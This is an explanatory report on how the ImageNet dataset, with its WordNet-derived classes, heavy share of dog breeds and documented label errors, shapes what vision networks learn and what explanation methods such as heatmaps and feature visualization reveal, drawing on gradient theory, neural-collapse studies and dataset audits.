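# Whether ImageNet has shaped what vision networks learn and what explanations of them show

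## ImageNet, vision networks and explanation methods

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each with a label that names something in the picture. Fei-Fei Li's research group, then at Princeton, presented it in 2009, and it soon became a standard resource in computer vision, the field that builds programs to interpret images. Most of the research uses a subset of 1,000 categories and roughly 1.2 million training images, which the organisers of a yearly competition finalised in 2012. Researchers have used this subset to train programs, rank them, and study how trained programs work inside by running its pictures through them.

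Relying so heavily on ImageNet can make it hard to tell whether a finding applies to vision networks in general or reflects what is in ImageNet. For example, if a study finds that many internal parts of vision networks respond to fur and snouts, the reason might be that more than one in ten ImageNet categories is a dog breed. Distinguishing the two explanations requires some knowledge of ImageNet and of the networks and explanation methods that depend on it.

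### How the collection came about

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups words with the same meaning into "synsets" (synonym sets) and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy. For example, "car" and "automobile" share a synset, and the synset for "chair" lies under the one for "furniture" (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). WordNet has around 80,000 noun synsets, and Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, set out to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. Their first version covered 5,247 synsets with 3.2 million images. By August 2014, the collection had grown to 21,841 synsets and 14,197,122 images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Researchers call this larger collection ImageNet-21k.

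The team searched for pictures by sending the words of each synset to several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team ran several queries for each synset. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so the team searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". It also translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one search result in ten showed the thing named. The team gathered more than 10,000 candidate images per synset on average and had people sort them.

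Those people were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Each worker saw candidate pictures, the definition of one synset and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the thing defined. Deng and colleagues encouraged workers to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder categories needed more votes. At least ten workers voted on an initial sample from each synset, and Deng and colleagues used the pattern of agreement to calculate a confidence score for a given tally of votes. Two votes in favour and none against gave a score of 0.97 for "cat" but only 0.83 for "Burmese cat". Workers then voted on each remaining picture until its score passed a set threshold.

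A label in ImageNet is therefore the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a picture contains a whippet. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that workers had no alternative labels to choose from. A photograph of a whippet on a sofa beside a child can be labelled "whippet", with no label for the sofa or the child. The procedure also let some wrong labels through and affected which pictures were included. Later audits have measured both effects.

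### The 1,000 classes

In 2010 the group started a yearly competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, whose main task was to name the object in a photograph by choosing from 1,000 classes. For the first year the organisers drew synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they replaced 321 of them. They dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach" because programs now also had to locate the object, and it is hard to draw a box around a beach. They replaced another 90 in 2012, and the list has not changed since. This final version is called ImageNet-1k. In most research papers, and in the rest of this report, "ImageNet" without a suffix means ImageNet-1k.

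ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers did not release the test labels, so researchers usually report results on the validation images.

No class in the list may be an ancestor of another in the WordNet hierarchy, so "dog" and "whippet" cannot both appear. This rule does not fix how finely the list divides things, a property called label granularity. According to the organisers' announcement, ImageNet (2012), the list mixes end points of the hierarchy with categories that have further subdivisions. The same organisers chose coarser classes in 2013 for a task in which programs had to find every object in a scene. They merged the bird species into a single class, "bird", and did the same elsewhere, ending up with 200 classes. Many of the training photographs were the same as before.

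All 90 classes added in 2012 were dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted to test finer distinctions. The essay *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* contrasts telling a miniature schnauzer from a dalmatian with the very different problem of telling a lobster from a teakettle. The 2012 competition also had a separate trial task in which a program received a box around a dog and had to state its confidence that the dog belonged to a particular breed. The exchange brought the number of breeds to 120, so about 30 must have been on the list already. Hardt and Recht count 118 breeds, but either count is about 12% of the classes. It is not clear why the organisers picked dogs, when earlier datasets of this kind had used birds or clothing.

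The list has many classes in other categories too. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) counts 59 classes of birds, 49 of clothing, 44 of wheeled vehicles, 27 of insects and 26 of musical instruments. Only three of the 1,000 classes are for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The larger collection from which the 1,000 were taken has 2,832 categories of people, although only 139 of them count as both safe and possible to illustrate, according to *Addressing Weak Decision Boundaries in Image Classification by Leveraging Web Search* (2023).

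Many of the photographs nevertheless include people. Yang and colleagues found at least one face in 17% of the images, with the share reaching 59% in the clothing classes and staying under 2% in the bird classes. A network trained on ImageNet therefore receives many pictures of people but almost no labels for people.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. A vision network is a long calculation that turns these numbers into one score for each class on its list.

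The classic design is the convolutional network. Its first layer consists of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the picture, and at every position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products. This gives a new grid, or map, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern, which might be an edge between dark and light. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) describes how each later layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer before, while steps in between shrink the maps and add non-linear operations, such as setting negative values to zero. Without the non-linear operations, the whole stack would reduce to one weighted sum. Because later filters combine the outputs of earlier ones, they can respond to larger and more complex patterns,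 such as a curve made of a few edges or an eye made of curves around a dark spot.

A unit is a single channel or neuron in this calculation, and its response to any picture can be measured. A feature is a property of the image that some part of the network's internal activity responds to. It can be simple (a vertical edge) or complex (a floppy ear), and it may not have a name in any human language.

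Near its end the network condenses the maps into a list of numbers f, the feature vector. Every class c has its own list of weights w(c) and a constant b(c), and its score is

score(c) = w(c) · f + b(c),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A further step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(c) = exp(score(c)) / Σ exp(score(k)), with the sum running over all classes k on the list.

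The network learns its filters through training, which begins with random weights. Engineers run labelled pictures through the network in small batches, and after each batch an algorithm shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, −log p(y), where y is the correct class. The loss therefore depends on the class list. Confusing whippets with greyhounds adds a good deal to the loss if the list has both breeds, but nothing if it has only "dog".

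Many newer networks use another design, the transformer, which splits the image into patches and mixes information among them. Transformers used for classification produce the same kind of scores.

### Pretraining and transfer

Features learned on one task can be reused for another. A hospital with two thousand labelled scans, for example, has too few to train a large network from scratch. It can instead take a network already trained on ImageNet, remove the last layer with its 1,000 sets of weights, and train a new last layer for its own classes. It can leave the earlier weights as they are or adjust them too, and practitioners call this adjustment fine-tuning. The training on ImageNet is called pretraining, and the reuse is called transfer. Yang and colleagues transferred networks from ImageNet to four other tasks: recognizing objects in another dataset, recognizing scenes, locating objects,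 and classifying attributes of faces. The new task doesn't use ImageNet's class list, but any effect the list had on the features is carried over in the weights.

Some kinds of training don't use a class list. In self-supervised training, the task comes from the images themselves. For example, the network may have to produce similar features for two crops of the same photograph. Image-text models, of which CLIP is the best known, learn to match images with their captions. Both are useful for comparison, because a network trained on ImageNet's images without its labels can help separate the influence of the images from that of the labels.

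### Methods of explanation

Explanation methods are meant to give a readable account of what the millions of weights in a trained network do. A good explanation should be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network actually uses, and an explanation can look plausible without being faithful.

Heatmaps (also called saliency or attribution maps) explain a network's prediction about a single picture by scoring each pixel or region by its importance to the result. Some methods cover each region in turn and record how much the network's score for its predicted class drops. Others trace the response backwards through the layers to the pixels. For example, when a network correctly classifies a photograph of a whippet on a lawn, the prediction appears to rest on the animal if the heatmap is bright over the dog's head, but it may rest on the background if the grass is bright instead.

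Feature visualization shows what a unit or a class responds to, and it needs no photograph. An algorithm starts from random pixels and changes them step by step to increase the chosen unit's response. It searches for the image x that maximizes a(x) − λR(x), where a(x) is the unit's response, R(x) is a penalty for looking unlike a natural image, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without this kind of penalty, the images are often hard to recognize. For a unit that responds to dogs' heads, the result might be a field of snouts and eyes. DeepDream, a related technique from 2015, became famous for pictures full of dogs.

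Concept explanations describe a unit or a prediction in words. A researcher might take a few thousand photographs in which people have outlined beds, lamps and grass, run them through the network, and check where a unit responds. If its strong responses fall mostly inside the outlines of beds, the researcher calls it a bed detector. To explain a prediction, the researcher might collect pictures of stripes, find the pattern of internal activity that goes with them, and measure how much strengthening that pattern raises the score for "zebra".

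The probe dataset is the set of images that a researcher runs through a trained network to produce an explanation. It can be unrelated to the training data, and replacing it does not change the network but may well change the explanation. For example, a unit might respond to any pale, smooth, rounded surface. Two researchers could both report their measurements of it correctly, yet one might call it a pillow detector after probing it with photographs of bedrooms, and the other an egg detector after probing it with photographs of food.

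Explanation methods differ in how much they depend on probe images. Concept explanations require a set of them. A heatmap needs only the image it explains, but testing whether a heatmap method works requires many images, and the choice of images can affect the result. Feature visualization seems to need no probe images to produce its synthetic image, but researchers often show that image beside the dataset photographs that activate the unit most.

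### Where ImageNet enters

ImageNet has several uses in training and explaining vision networks. As a training set, it shapes a network's weights. As a pretraining dataset, it also shapes the weights, which are then used for a task with other images and classes. As a probe dataset, it leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the images used to produce an explanation.

Using ImageNet as a test set also leaves a network's weights unchanged, but it determines which networks look good. The competition's scoring rule had to allow for how the pictures were labelled. A program could submit five labels for each picture, and its error was 0 if any of them matched the one label on record and 1 otherwise. The average over all pictures is the top-5 error. The stated reason for allowing five guesses was that a program should not lose points for naming an object that is in the picture but missing from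 the record.

A typical study combines several of these uses. A researcher downloads a network that others have trained on ImageNet and selected for its ImageNet accuracy, and explains it with pictures from the ImageNet validation set. If the explanations contain many animals, the researcher cannot tell from the study alone whether this is due to the training data, the selection of the network, or the pictures used to explain it.

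### The three questions

ImageNet could shape the features a network learns through its images or through its list of classes. Its 120 dog breeds, for example, could matter because the training images contain so many dogs, or because the loss penalizes confusing one breed with another.

ImageNet could affect explanations in two ways. The first is through the network's training. If training on ImageNet has given the network many fur detectors, a faithful explanation will show fur. The second is through the probe images, which are shown to the trained network to produce the explanation. If these come from ImageNet, the explanation carries traces of the dataset that may be absent from the network's features. Changing the probe images is enough to remove the second effect, but removing the first requires retraining the network.

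A ranking of heatmap methods, or a claim about what networks rely on, may have been tested on ImageNet and hardly anywhere else. It might also hold for X-rays, satellite pictures or ordinary photographs from another source, but showing that takes separate evidence. If researchers kept the designs and methods that did well on ImageNet and dropped the rest, the dataset has also affected networks that never trained on it.

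### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can derive from theory which features a given class list should favour, under stated assumptions, but real networks may meet those assumptions only loosely. Audits of the dataset count its breeds, wrong labels and typical backgrounds. They show that a network could have learned some regularity, but not whether it did.

The best evidence about cause and effect comes from retraining. Researchers keep the network design and training procedure fixed, change the classes or the pictures, and compare the results. But these changes rarely alter only one thing. Removing the dog classes, for example, usually removes the dog photographs too and leaves fewer images and classes, so a careful experiment has to control for these differences. Full-scale training is also expensive, which tempts people to use small networks and datasets.

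Testing a trained network on altered images shows what its predictions depend on. A researcher might paste the whippet onto a street, or give a cat the skin of an elephant, and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the background or surface texture mattered. Showing that ImageNet caused this dependence requires running the same test on networks trained differently. Inspecting units directly has a similar limit, since finding a dog detector does not establish that ImageNet's breed labels produced it. Inspection is further complicated by its reliance on explanation methods that use their own probe images.

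Tests of explanation methods can isolate the effect of the probe images by keeping the network the same and changing only the images, so that any change in the explanation is due to them. These tests don't measure the effect of training. Comparisons across datasets address the third question most directly, but when a finding fails to recur, the reason is often hard to find because two datasets differ in subject, size, resolution and labelling all at once. Evidence of the effect on researchers comes from the historical record, which shows which datasets they used and what reasons they gave, but not which methods would have won without ImageNet.

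## Theory of how a class list shapes features

In ordinary supervised training, the class list can change a network's weights only through the loss. Its influence can therefore be worked out from the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each number inside the network changes. Training moves the weights against this gradient.

### What one picture does to the features

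Theoretical papers usually write h for the feature vector that the scoring formula called f. Substituting the formula for the probabilities into the loss, −log p(y), gives

L = −score(y) + log Σ exp(score(k)), with the sum running over all classes k.

As Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, explain, the first term rewards a high score for the correct class and the second holds the scores down. The derivative of L with respect to score(k) is p(k) for a wrong class and p(y) − 1 for the correct one. Since score(k) changes with h at the rate w(k), the chain rule gives

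∂L/∂h = Σ (p(k) − [k = y]) w(k),

where [k = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The probabilities add up to one, so p(y) − 1 is minus the sum of the wrong probabilities. Training therefore pushes h in the direction

−∂L/∂h = Σ p(k) (w(y) − w(k)), with the sum now running over the wrong classes only.

Each term points from a wrong class towards the correct one, weighted by the probability that the network gave to the wrong class. Classes with probabilities near zero add almost nothing, so training on the picture pushes its features mainly along directions that separate its class from the few it gets confused with. The training algorithm can change h only by passing this push back through the layers and adjusting their filters. The labels affect the filters only in this way.

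Suppose a network sees a Norwich terrier and gives 0.50 to that breed, 0.45 to the Norfolk terrier and 0.05 to classes that are not dogs. The push on h is

0.45 (w(Norwich) − w(Norfolk)) + 0.05 (w(Norwich) − w(other)),

where w(other) is the average weight vector of the remaining classes, each counted by its probability. The two breeds look much alike except that the Norwich terrier's ears stand up and the Norfolk terrier's fold over. Most of the push is therefore towards features such as ear shape. If all the breeds are merged into one class, "dog", the same network gives that class 0.95, and the push shrinks to 0.05 (w(dog) − w(other)). The part that separated the two terriers is gone, and this photograph now gives the network hardly any reason to improve its response to ears.

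The size of the push depends on the difference between w(Norwich) and w(Norfolk) as well as on the probabilities, and that difference may be small at first. But training also adjusts the weight vectors. The gradient for w(k) is (p(k) − [k = y]) h, so the same photograph moves w(Norwich) towards its features, h, and w(Norfolk) away from them.

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) show in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* that the loss on fine labels equals the loss on coarse labels plus a term for mistakes within each coarse class. For the terrier, the fine loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.69 and the coarse loss is −ln 0.95 = 0.05. The remaining 0.64 comes from confusing one dog with another.

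### How much of the label concerns dogs

One picture shows which way training pushes the features. Counting the information in the labels gives a rough idea of how much the whole class list is about dogs. The figures below come from arithmetic on the class counts, not a published measurement, and assume that all classes are equally common.

A bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A label that picks one of 1,000 equal classes carries log2(1,000) = 9.97 bits. This total can be divided by imagining that the label first names a group, such as dogs, and then a class within it. With 120 breeds, the second step applies to 12% of the pictures, so telling breeds apart accounts for

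0.12 × log2(120) = 0.83 bits per picture on average.

For the three classes of people, the figure is 0.003 × log2(3), or about 0.005 bits. The labels carry more than 150 times as much information about breeds of dog as about kinds of people. Merging the breeds into one class would reduce the information in a label to 9.14 bits.

The share of the network's capacity that goes to telling dogs apart can differ from breeds' 8% share of the label bits, because the bits depend only on how common the classes are. If every breed wore a collar of its own colour, the labels would still carry 0.83 bits about breeds, but a few colour detectors would be enough to tell them apart. Networks also share features between classes, so a detector for pointed ears can help with foxes and cats as well as terriers. The gradient also depends on what the network currently confuses. A patch of blue water may separate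 the scuba diver from the bridegroom early in training, while the two terriers stay hard to tell apart for much longer. Breeds could then take up more of the training signal than their share of the bits suggests.

### Neural collapse

The gradient describes a single training step, whereas Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the result of many. They trained 480 networks of three designs on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and continued training long after the networks classified nearly all their training pictures correctly. They called the pattern they found neural collapse.

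During collapse, the feature vectors of all training pictures in a class draw together around their average, the class mean. The class means also spread out evenly. Measured from the average of all the pictures, they approach equal lengths and equal angles, and for C classes

the cosine of the angle between any two class means → −1/(C − 1).

With three classes, the class means end up 120 degrees apart. With 1,000 classes, every pair is just over 90 degrees apart. Each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean, and the network ends up assigning a picture to the class whose mean is nearest to the picture's features.

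For this arrangement, *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) assumes equally common classes and a feature vector with at least C − 1 entries, where C is the number of classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are roughly equal in size, and the feature vector of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has 2,048 entries, more than the 999 required.

Theorists have proved that collapse is the best solution in a simplified model where training can move every picture's h freely. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) point out in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that the loss in this model depends only on the labels, so the images play no part. Two photographs of whippets would end up with the same features however different they looked.

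If collapse were complete, the last layer would keep no information about an image except its class. A whippet on a sofa beside a child and a whippet on a beach would have identical feature vectors, so the sofa, the child and the beach could not be recovered. Similarities between classes would also be lost, and two breeds of terrier would be as far apart as a terrier and a teapot. The class list alone would determine the geometry of the last layer. Dogs would occupy 120 separate points if the list had 120 breeds, but a single point if it had only "dog".

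### Where real networks depart from collapse

Networks trained on ImageNet stop well short of full collapse. Papyan's team used only 600 images per class and left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping and altering training pictures. Augmentation makes collapse harder to reach, but even without it, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation in their results was above 1 for ImageNet, compared with about 0.0001 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, according to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026). The extra training also didn't reliably improve accuracy on new ImageNet pictures, which rose from 47.3% to 50.1% for one network design but fell from 65.4% to 64.5% and from 65.0% to 62.4% for the other two. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further, stating that inspecting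 the feature layers of deep networks does not support the collapse hypothesis.

Kornblith and colleagues measured networks trained in the more usual way. Their index of class separation is one minus the ratio of the average distance between pictures of the same class to the average distance between pictures in general, so full collapse would give 1. ResNet-50 with the standard loss scored 0.349, which means two pictures of the same class were still about 65% as far apart, on average, as two pictures chosen regardless of class. Much of what the labels ignore could survive in that variation.

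Still, the same experiments support the direction of the prediction. In one variant of the loss, Kornblith and colleagues changed a single setting, the temperature, which raised class separation from 0.236 to 0.770. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.9% to 77.6%. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the frozen features fell from 62.9% to 25.7% for car models, but only from 91.7% to 89.3% for cat and dog breeds. Of the 37 breeds tested, 25 are ImageNet classes. Stronger separation reduced accuracy far more on distinctions missing from the class list than on those in it. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) also reports cases in which more collapse on the training pictures went with worse transfer, and finds that collapse does not appear on test pictures.

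Even a network that seems to have collapsed can keep distinctions that its labels leave out. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu took the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and merged them in pairs, for example airplanes with dogs. A network trained on the five merged labels arranged its features in five clusters, as collapse predicts, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. By grouping the features without looking at the original labels, the researchers could train a classifier that was 93% accurate on all ten classes. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG.

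The separation between merged classes also weakened when the classes looked alike. In a related dataset with 100 classes in 20 natural groups, the features of crabs and lobsters overlapped, as did those of bicycles and motorcycles, while those of buses stayed separate from those of bicycles. The difference between two terriers is more like that between a crab and a lobster than that between an airplane and a dog. If ImageNet had only one class for dogs, networks would probably separate similar breeds less clearly, but might still distinguish a chihuahua from a Great Dane.

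### A theorem on fine and coarse labels

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct theoretical result on label granularity. It uses artificial images from two broad classes, such as cats and dogs, each divided into k subclasses, such as breeds. Each image is a set of patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. Some patches contain a feature shared by every member of the broad class, a similar number contain a feature found in only one subclass, and the rest are noise. All the features are at right angles to one another and equally strong.

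An easy image has both kinds of feature. A hard image lacks the common feature and has some distracting patterns, including faint traces of the other broad class. It might be a close-up of fur with no ears or face. The network is trained only on easy images, with either the two broad labels or the subclass labels, and is then tested on distinguishing the broad classes in both kinds of image.

Hong and colleagues prove that, as d grows, a network trained on the broad labels makes almost no mistakes on easy images, but its error on hard images stays above a fixed level even after very long training. A network trained on subclass labels learns the rare features as well as the common ones, so its error becomes negligible on both kinds of image.

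The proof follows the growth of individual units. At the start, a small group of units happens to respond to each feature, and these groups are about equally strong. Under the broad label "dog", the common feature appears in every easy picture of a dog, but a given breed's feature appears in only about one in k of them, so the units for the common feature grow about k times as fast. Once they are strong enough to classify the training pictures, the probabilities given to wrong labels approach zero, and the training updates to the features shrink too, as they did for the merged terriers. The units for the breed features are still very weak at that point. Under breed labels, the common feature and the breed's own feature both appear in every easy picture of the breed, so their units grow at about the same rate.

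This differs from the CIFAR-10 result, where subclasses remained visible after training on merged labels, probably because the merged classes had little in common. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also prove that, in a small network trained on four clusters of data under two labels, clusters with the same label stay separate. The centres of their clusters are at right angles, so two clusters under one label share no feature that the network could use as a shortcut, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that such a feature exists. Dogs share snouts, fur and four legs, so a merged class of dogs is closer to the model of Hong and colleagues.

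The theorem makes other assumptions that fit ImageNet less well. It assumes that features don't overlap, but more than one breed has pointed ears. It also assumes there are no hard pictures or wrong labels, but real training sets contain both. Its network has only two layers, and the weights of the last layer stay fixed during training. The number of subclasses must grow with d, but no faster than d to the power 0.4, so the theorem gives no threshold for a list of 120 breeds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that extremely fine labels do harm, and in their experiments accuracy falls again when the labels become too fine.

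Pirovano and colleagues found that whether fine labels help also depends on boundary redundancy, their term for boundaries between fine classes that are irrelevant to the broad task. For example, the boundaries that separate cats from dogs don't help separate animals from vehicles. When redundancy was high, small networks trained on fine labels never beat those trained directly on the broad labels. When they grouped cats with trucks and dogs with cars, the fine and coarse boundaries largely coincided, and fine labels helped. A fine class list can therefore teach a network extra features without making it better at a broader task. This is compatible with the theorem, which attributes the benefit of fine labels to rare, hard pictures that have little effect on average accuracy.

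### Early layers and training without labels

These results mostly concern the last layer, or networks with only one layer of features, so they give little guidance about early layers, whose filters respond to edges and colours that almost any class list would make useful. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with nine different losses differed mainly in the last third of their layers. This suggests that the details of the training task have little effect on early features, but all the networks were trained on the same 1,000 classes, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the class list.

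The theory also doesn't fully describe how features are arranged. The theorem predicts that coarse labels leave rare features weak, but *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that a network trained on four broad labels organized its features differently from one trained on 1,000 classes, and not just more coarsely.

Self-supervised training has no class weights w(k), so the derivation does not apply to it. The class list can still affect what a network learns, because it brought many photographs of dogs into the training set. None of these results lets us predict how strongly those photographs alone would favour detectors for fur and snouts.

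## Audits of ImageNet's images and labels

The training loss counts only an image's recorded label as correct, whatever else the image contains. Several groups have checked these labels by having people look at the images again. Most of this work covers the validation images, which are few enough to review by hand.

### Wrong and incomplete labels

Because ImageNet's workers judged one label at a time, a feather boa was labelled "quill" and a school bus "passenger car". In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the validation set, letting raters compare labels.

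Checking every picture against 1,000 classes by hand was impractical, so the team used trained networks to shortlist labels. Five computer vision experts labeled 256 images, and the team compared their labels with the suggestions of 19 networks. It kept six networks whose suggestions covered 97% of the experts' labels. If all the networks predicted a picture's original label, the team kept that label without further review. Five raters reviewed each of the other 24,889 pictures and answered yes, no or maybe to each candidate label, with up to eight labels shown at once. A statistical model combined the answers and allowed for each rater's error rate. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth rater, because most people cannot tell many of the species apart.

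The team assigned 57,553 labels to 46,837 images and dropped the 3,163 images that received no label. About 29% of the re-examined images, roughly 7,200 or 14% of the validation set, either showed several objects from the class list or showed one object that the list names twice. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of validation images show objects from more than one class. One image labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a monitor, a desk, a printer and an iPod, which all have their own classes.

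The number of labels that are simply wrong is harder to estimate. The original label was among the acceptable ones for 90% of the pictures that Beyer's team relabelled, but the new labels contain mistakes too. Kisel and colleagues compared the corrections from several earlier audits. About 57% of the validation images had been reviewed in more than one audit, but images with identical labels in every audit that reviewed them made up only 33% of the validation set. Where the audits agreed, the original label was correct almost 94% of the time, although these were probably the easier pictures. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues also studied how the yes-or-no question biases labels, and proposed a different procedure for collecting them.

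Beyer and colleagues also used the relabelled images to check what better scores on ImageNet mean. They counted a network's top guess as correct if it matched any of the new labels. A one-point gain on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the networks they tested, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

Part of the reason may be that strong networks had learned to predict which of several correct labels ImageNet recorded. Most pictures of a "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard. Choosing at random among the correct labels would match the recorded one 29.9% of the time for this class, but two of the best networks matched it 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern across 253 classes that often appear together or mean nearly the same thing, and concluded that the networks were exploiting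 biases in the labelling. But a network that always named the most prominent object would also beat random choice, so some of the advantage could come from a sensible preference.

### Overlapping classes

Some errors come from the class list, so more careful labelling cannot fix them. Kisel and colleagues identified 151 problematic classes and sorted them into 48 groups. Some classes are special cases of others (a "bathtub" is also a "tub"), and some are parts of others, such as "space bar" and "computer keyboard". Others usually appear together, like "sea anemone" and "anemone fish", or are near-synonyms, like "laptop" and "notebook".

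In a few classes, the pictures do not match the class's definition. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens for focusing the sun's rays to start a fire, but the class contains pictures of sunglasses, which already have their own class. The class "tiger cat" is supposed to contain striped domestic cats, but it also contains South American wild cats, which share the name, and many tigers. OpenCLIP, an open version of the image-text model CLIP, classified 24% of the training pictures in this class as tigers, 57% as tabby cats and only 7% as tiger cats. OpenCLIP makes mistakes, but it is very unlikely to mistake house cats for tigers that often.

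Near-synonymous labels can teach a network to rely on incidental differences between their images. Suppose a network cannot distinguish laptops from notebooks and gives each a probability of 0.5. The push on the features is then 0.5 (w(laptop) − w(notebook)) for a picture labelled "laptop" and the exact opposite for one labelled "notebook", where w is the final-layer weight vector for each class. The pushes cancel for features that are equally common in both classes. But if the laptops happen to sit on wooden desks more often, training strengthens the network's response to wood. This follows from the gradient, but the audits did not test whether it happens in practice.

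The training and validation images also differ in some classes. The training pictures for "canoe" mostly show canoes, with many kayaks and other boats, but every validation picture in the class shows a kayak. For "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation pictures show the same building in Buenos Aires. Kisel and colleagues also found 797 validation images with an exact copy in the training set under a different label, so a network that had memorized the training copies would get these validation images wrong.

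### Wild animals

Experts can usually agree on an animal's species, so pictures of wild animals are a good test of label quality. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick examined the 269 wild animal classes, which make up 27% of the class list. Twenty specialists with at least graduate-level training reviewed the class definitions and all 13,450 validation images for these classes. Luccioni and Rolnick counted a label as right when the specialists were evenly split on it.

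Even so, 12.3% of the images had the wrong label. The share ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half the pictures were wrong. The mistakes follow patterns:

| Class | Wrong images | What most of the wrong images show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 96–98% | Domestic ferrets |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the European species) | 90% | American goldfinches |
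| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
| Crane (the bird) | 22% | Herons and egrets |

Many of these errors probably began with the image search. The black-footed ferret is endangered and nocturnal, so a search for "ferret" mostly returns pets. Workers without special training accepted these as black-footed ferrets. "Kit" can mean either the kit fox, which is a species, or a young fox of any species, so a search for the word can return both.

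The specialists judged 11.5% of the classes unclear. For example, "cricket" has no single accepted definition, and one class combines the names "hognose snake" and "sand viper", which belong to different species. Another 11.9% overlapped with other classes. "Meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate classes, although meerkats are a type of mongoose. Most elephants that fit the class "tusker" are African elephants, which have their own class. The rule that no class may be an ancestor of another in WordNet did not prevent these overlaps.

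People appear in 6.7% of the wildlife images, but they are concentrated in a few classes. In five fish classes (tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar), 61.6% of the images include people, usually someone holding up a catch. A network could therefore learn to treat hands as evidence of a tench. Another 4.5% of the wildlife images show more than one animal species, and 1.4% show a toy, a painting or some other imitation.

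The choice of species leans heavily towards the United States and Europe. Of the 25 bird classes that refer to a single species, 60% live in the United States and 48% in Europe, although these regions have only 8.4% and 5.0% of the world's bird species. The pictures within broader classes lean the same way. All the pictures in the "jay" class show jays, but 62% show the blue jay, one of 49 species. A network that does well on "jay" may therefore have learned little about jays elsewhere, many of which look quite different. Still, a competition's classes don't have to reflect the world's biodiversity, and photographs of common American birds are easy to find.

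### Rebuilding ImageNet from captions

Checking labels doesn't show whether the correctly labelled pictures are typical of what they depict. To find out, Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, built a second version of ImageNet without looking at any pictures and compared it with the original. They drew its images from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images with accompanying text, gathered from web pages dating from 2014 to 2021.

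Shirali and Hardt first searched for images whose text contained a name of an ImageNet class, which left 21 million images. Names can be ambiguous. "Puma" is another name for the cougar, but on the web it usually means a brand of sportswear. They therefore used CLIP to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and did the same for the class's name and WordNet definition. They kept an image only if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings was at least 0.82. They also removed images that matched more than one class and images with the class name written in them. The final set, LAIONet, had 822,000 images in 915 classes.

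To measure how alike the pictures in a class are, they computed CLIP embeddings of the images themselves and took the cosine similarity for pairs within the class:

s(i, j) = e(i) · e(j) / (|e(i)| |e(j)|),

where e(i) is the embedding of image i. The value is close to 1 if CLIP represents two images in nearly the same way. In almost two-thirds of the classes, the average similarity was significantly lower in LAIONet than in ImageNet, so LAIONet's pictures were more varied.

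Networks trained on ImageNet did worse on LAIONet. With all classes counted equally, accuracy fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, and by at least 10 for most of the highly accurate networks. It fell by another 5 to 10 points when Shirali and Hardt gave more weight to classes that were more common in LAIONet. The networks did worst on classes where the two datasets differed most in variety. Accuracy also fell on stricter versions of LAIONet. The drop was 10 to 15 points when Shirali and Hardt used another language model to compare the texts. When they kept only the 50 best-matching images per class, it was 7 to 10 points for the networks that did well on ImageNet.

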